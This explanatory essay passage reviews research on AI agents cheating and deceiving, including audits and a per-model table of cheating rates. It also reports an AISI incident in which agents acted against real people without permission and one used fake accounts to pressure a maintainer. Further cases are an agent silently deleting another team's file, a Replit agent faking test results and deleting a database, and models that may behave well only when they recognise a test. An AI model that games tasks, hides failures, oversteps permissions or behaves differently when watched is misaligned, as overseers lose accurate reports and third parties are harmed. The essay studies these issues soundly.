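Rates like these also depend on how closely someone checks. AISI calls its own figures lower bounds. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, audited 1,518 attempts by 22 models to solve a set of security problems. When the models were not told to avoid cheating, 37.1% of their successful attempts involved it. Two earlier audits found cheating in 0.3% of logs and 3.4% of successful attempts, respectively. The audits covered different models and conditions, but the gap is so large that low figures from a light check deserve little confidence.

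Kouremetis then told the models not to cheat. With the strictest wording, which threatened automatic failure, the share of attempts that involved cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5%. Eight models still passed some problems by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than before it. The models also shifted from the most obvious kind of cheating to a less obvious one. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) adds that agents sometimes mention such an instruction in their reasoning and then ignore it.

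The widest range of rates comes from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security and safety. The tracker reports how often 20 models cheat in 25 scenarios based on ordinary work. Gray Swan keeps the scenarios private so that developers can't train on them.

| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
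| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the seven lowest cheating rates all belong to models from those two companies. Faisal also describes a case on the border between cheating and deception. An agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. It told no lie, but anyone who assumed the job had gone well would have been wrong.

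GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models available, so a model can be highly capable without cheating often. But the table doesn't show that capability makes models more honest, since the companies at the top there may have worked harder to prevent cheating.

### A deception that came to light

In July 2026, AISI tested the hacking ability of agents that had open internet access and some safety filters switched off. AISI's *Incident Report* says that during these tests some agents took sustained action, without permission, against real people and organisations. Willison (2026) quotes the technical report, which lists 19 such instances in 122 attempts and no known resulting harm. Stokel-Walker emphasises the deception involved in *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*. AISI's October follow-up, *Investigating alignment failures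 in AISI's incident*, reports that Claude Mythos 5 used fake accounts to pressure a stranger who maintained a software project.

AISI's security team discovered all this when it noticed unusual data leaving the institute's systems, three days after the activity began. The team didn't have to catch an agent in a contradiction or read its internal activity. People's lies also mostly come out through outside evidence. A fake account may fool the person who receives its messages, but it doesn't hide the traffic from whoever runs the network.

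Simpler concealment can fail in the same way. Xu and colleagues mention a user of the coding service Replit who reported in 2025 that its agent had made up data and test results to hide its failures. The user said the agent had also deleted a live database, which is hard to explain away.

We can't use known incidents to estimate how often agents deceive. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* has collected 3,607 public reports of agents misbehaving. Users reported overeagerness in 43.4% of them and reward hacking in only 6.0%. Nobody has verified the reports, and an agent that deletes files is much easier to notice than one that fakes a result.

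### What a low rate means

GPT-6.2 Astra's rate of 0.8% may show that OpenAI has trained it not to cheat. Alternatively, the model may cheat in situations that Gray Swan didn't test. Its training might have covered only certain kinds of task, or it might recognise tests and behave well in them.

The large differences between developers support the view that training works. Models of similar capability cheat at different rates, so capability alone doesn't determine how often they cheat. Some models also have low rates across different tasks. *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026) tested seven models on two kinds of software task, which it calls active and passive deception. On average, the models deceived in 50% of the active tasks and 64% of the passive ones, while Claude Opus 4.8 deceived in 3.3% of the active tasks and none of the passive ones.

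A deception rate measured under one condition can give a badly wrong impression of a model. GPT-5.5 deceived in 2.5% of the active tasks and 44.2% of the passive ones. Grok 4.5's rate on the long tasks rose from 3% to almost 100% when Xu and colleagues added an inducement.

Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, reports the view that cheating on small matters warns of cheating on large ones. This has some experimental support. In *Supervised finetuning on low-harm reward hacking generalises*, training on tasks where cheating did minor harm raised successful cheating on tasks with serious harm from 28% to 78%, and this effect was stronger in GPT-4.1 than in the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. But a clean record on small matters can mislead, as it does with Sobel's patient enemy.

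Some evidence suggests that models recognise tests, but it is incomplete. When AISI replayed its July incident, newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that someone was testing them. They may have attacked less because they had improved or because they recognised the test. In the same replays, telling Claude Mythos 5 that the target was a real, uninvolved person didn't make it attack less, so at least for that model, believing the situation was only a test can't fully explain the attacks.

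Incomplete training explains most of these results without assuming that models plan around tests. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.5 had their high rates in tests too, some with fairly blatant inducements to deceive. A model trying to look honest whenever someone was watching would not behave that way. Training most likely reduces deception, but mainly in situations similar to those it covered. A few models could still be hiding a tendency to deceive, and a low average rate would not reveal it. Researchers could learn more by giving one model the same task many times, varying only how real it seems, and checking whether the rate of deception rises when the model is convinced that nobody is testing it.

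The two explanations for a low rate have different implications for how burdensome deception is. If training has made a model reluctant to deceive, the model may still be able to do it with little effort, just as an honest person may be a capable liar. Someone who removed that reluctance with further training could immediately have a skilled deceiver. If the model is instead holding back because it expects tests, it has to give up whatever it could have gained by cheating in every situation that might be a test.
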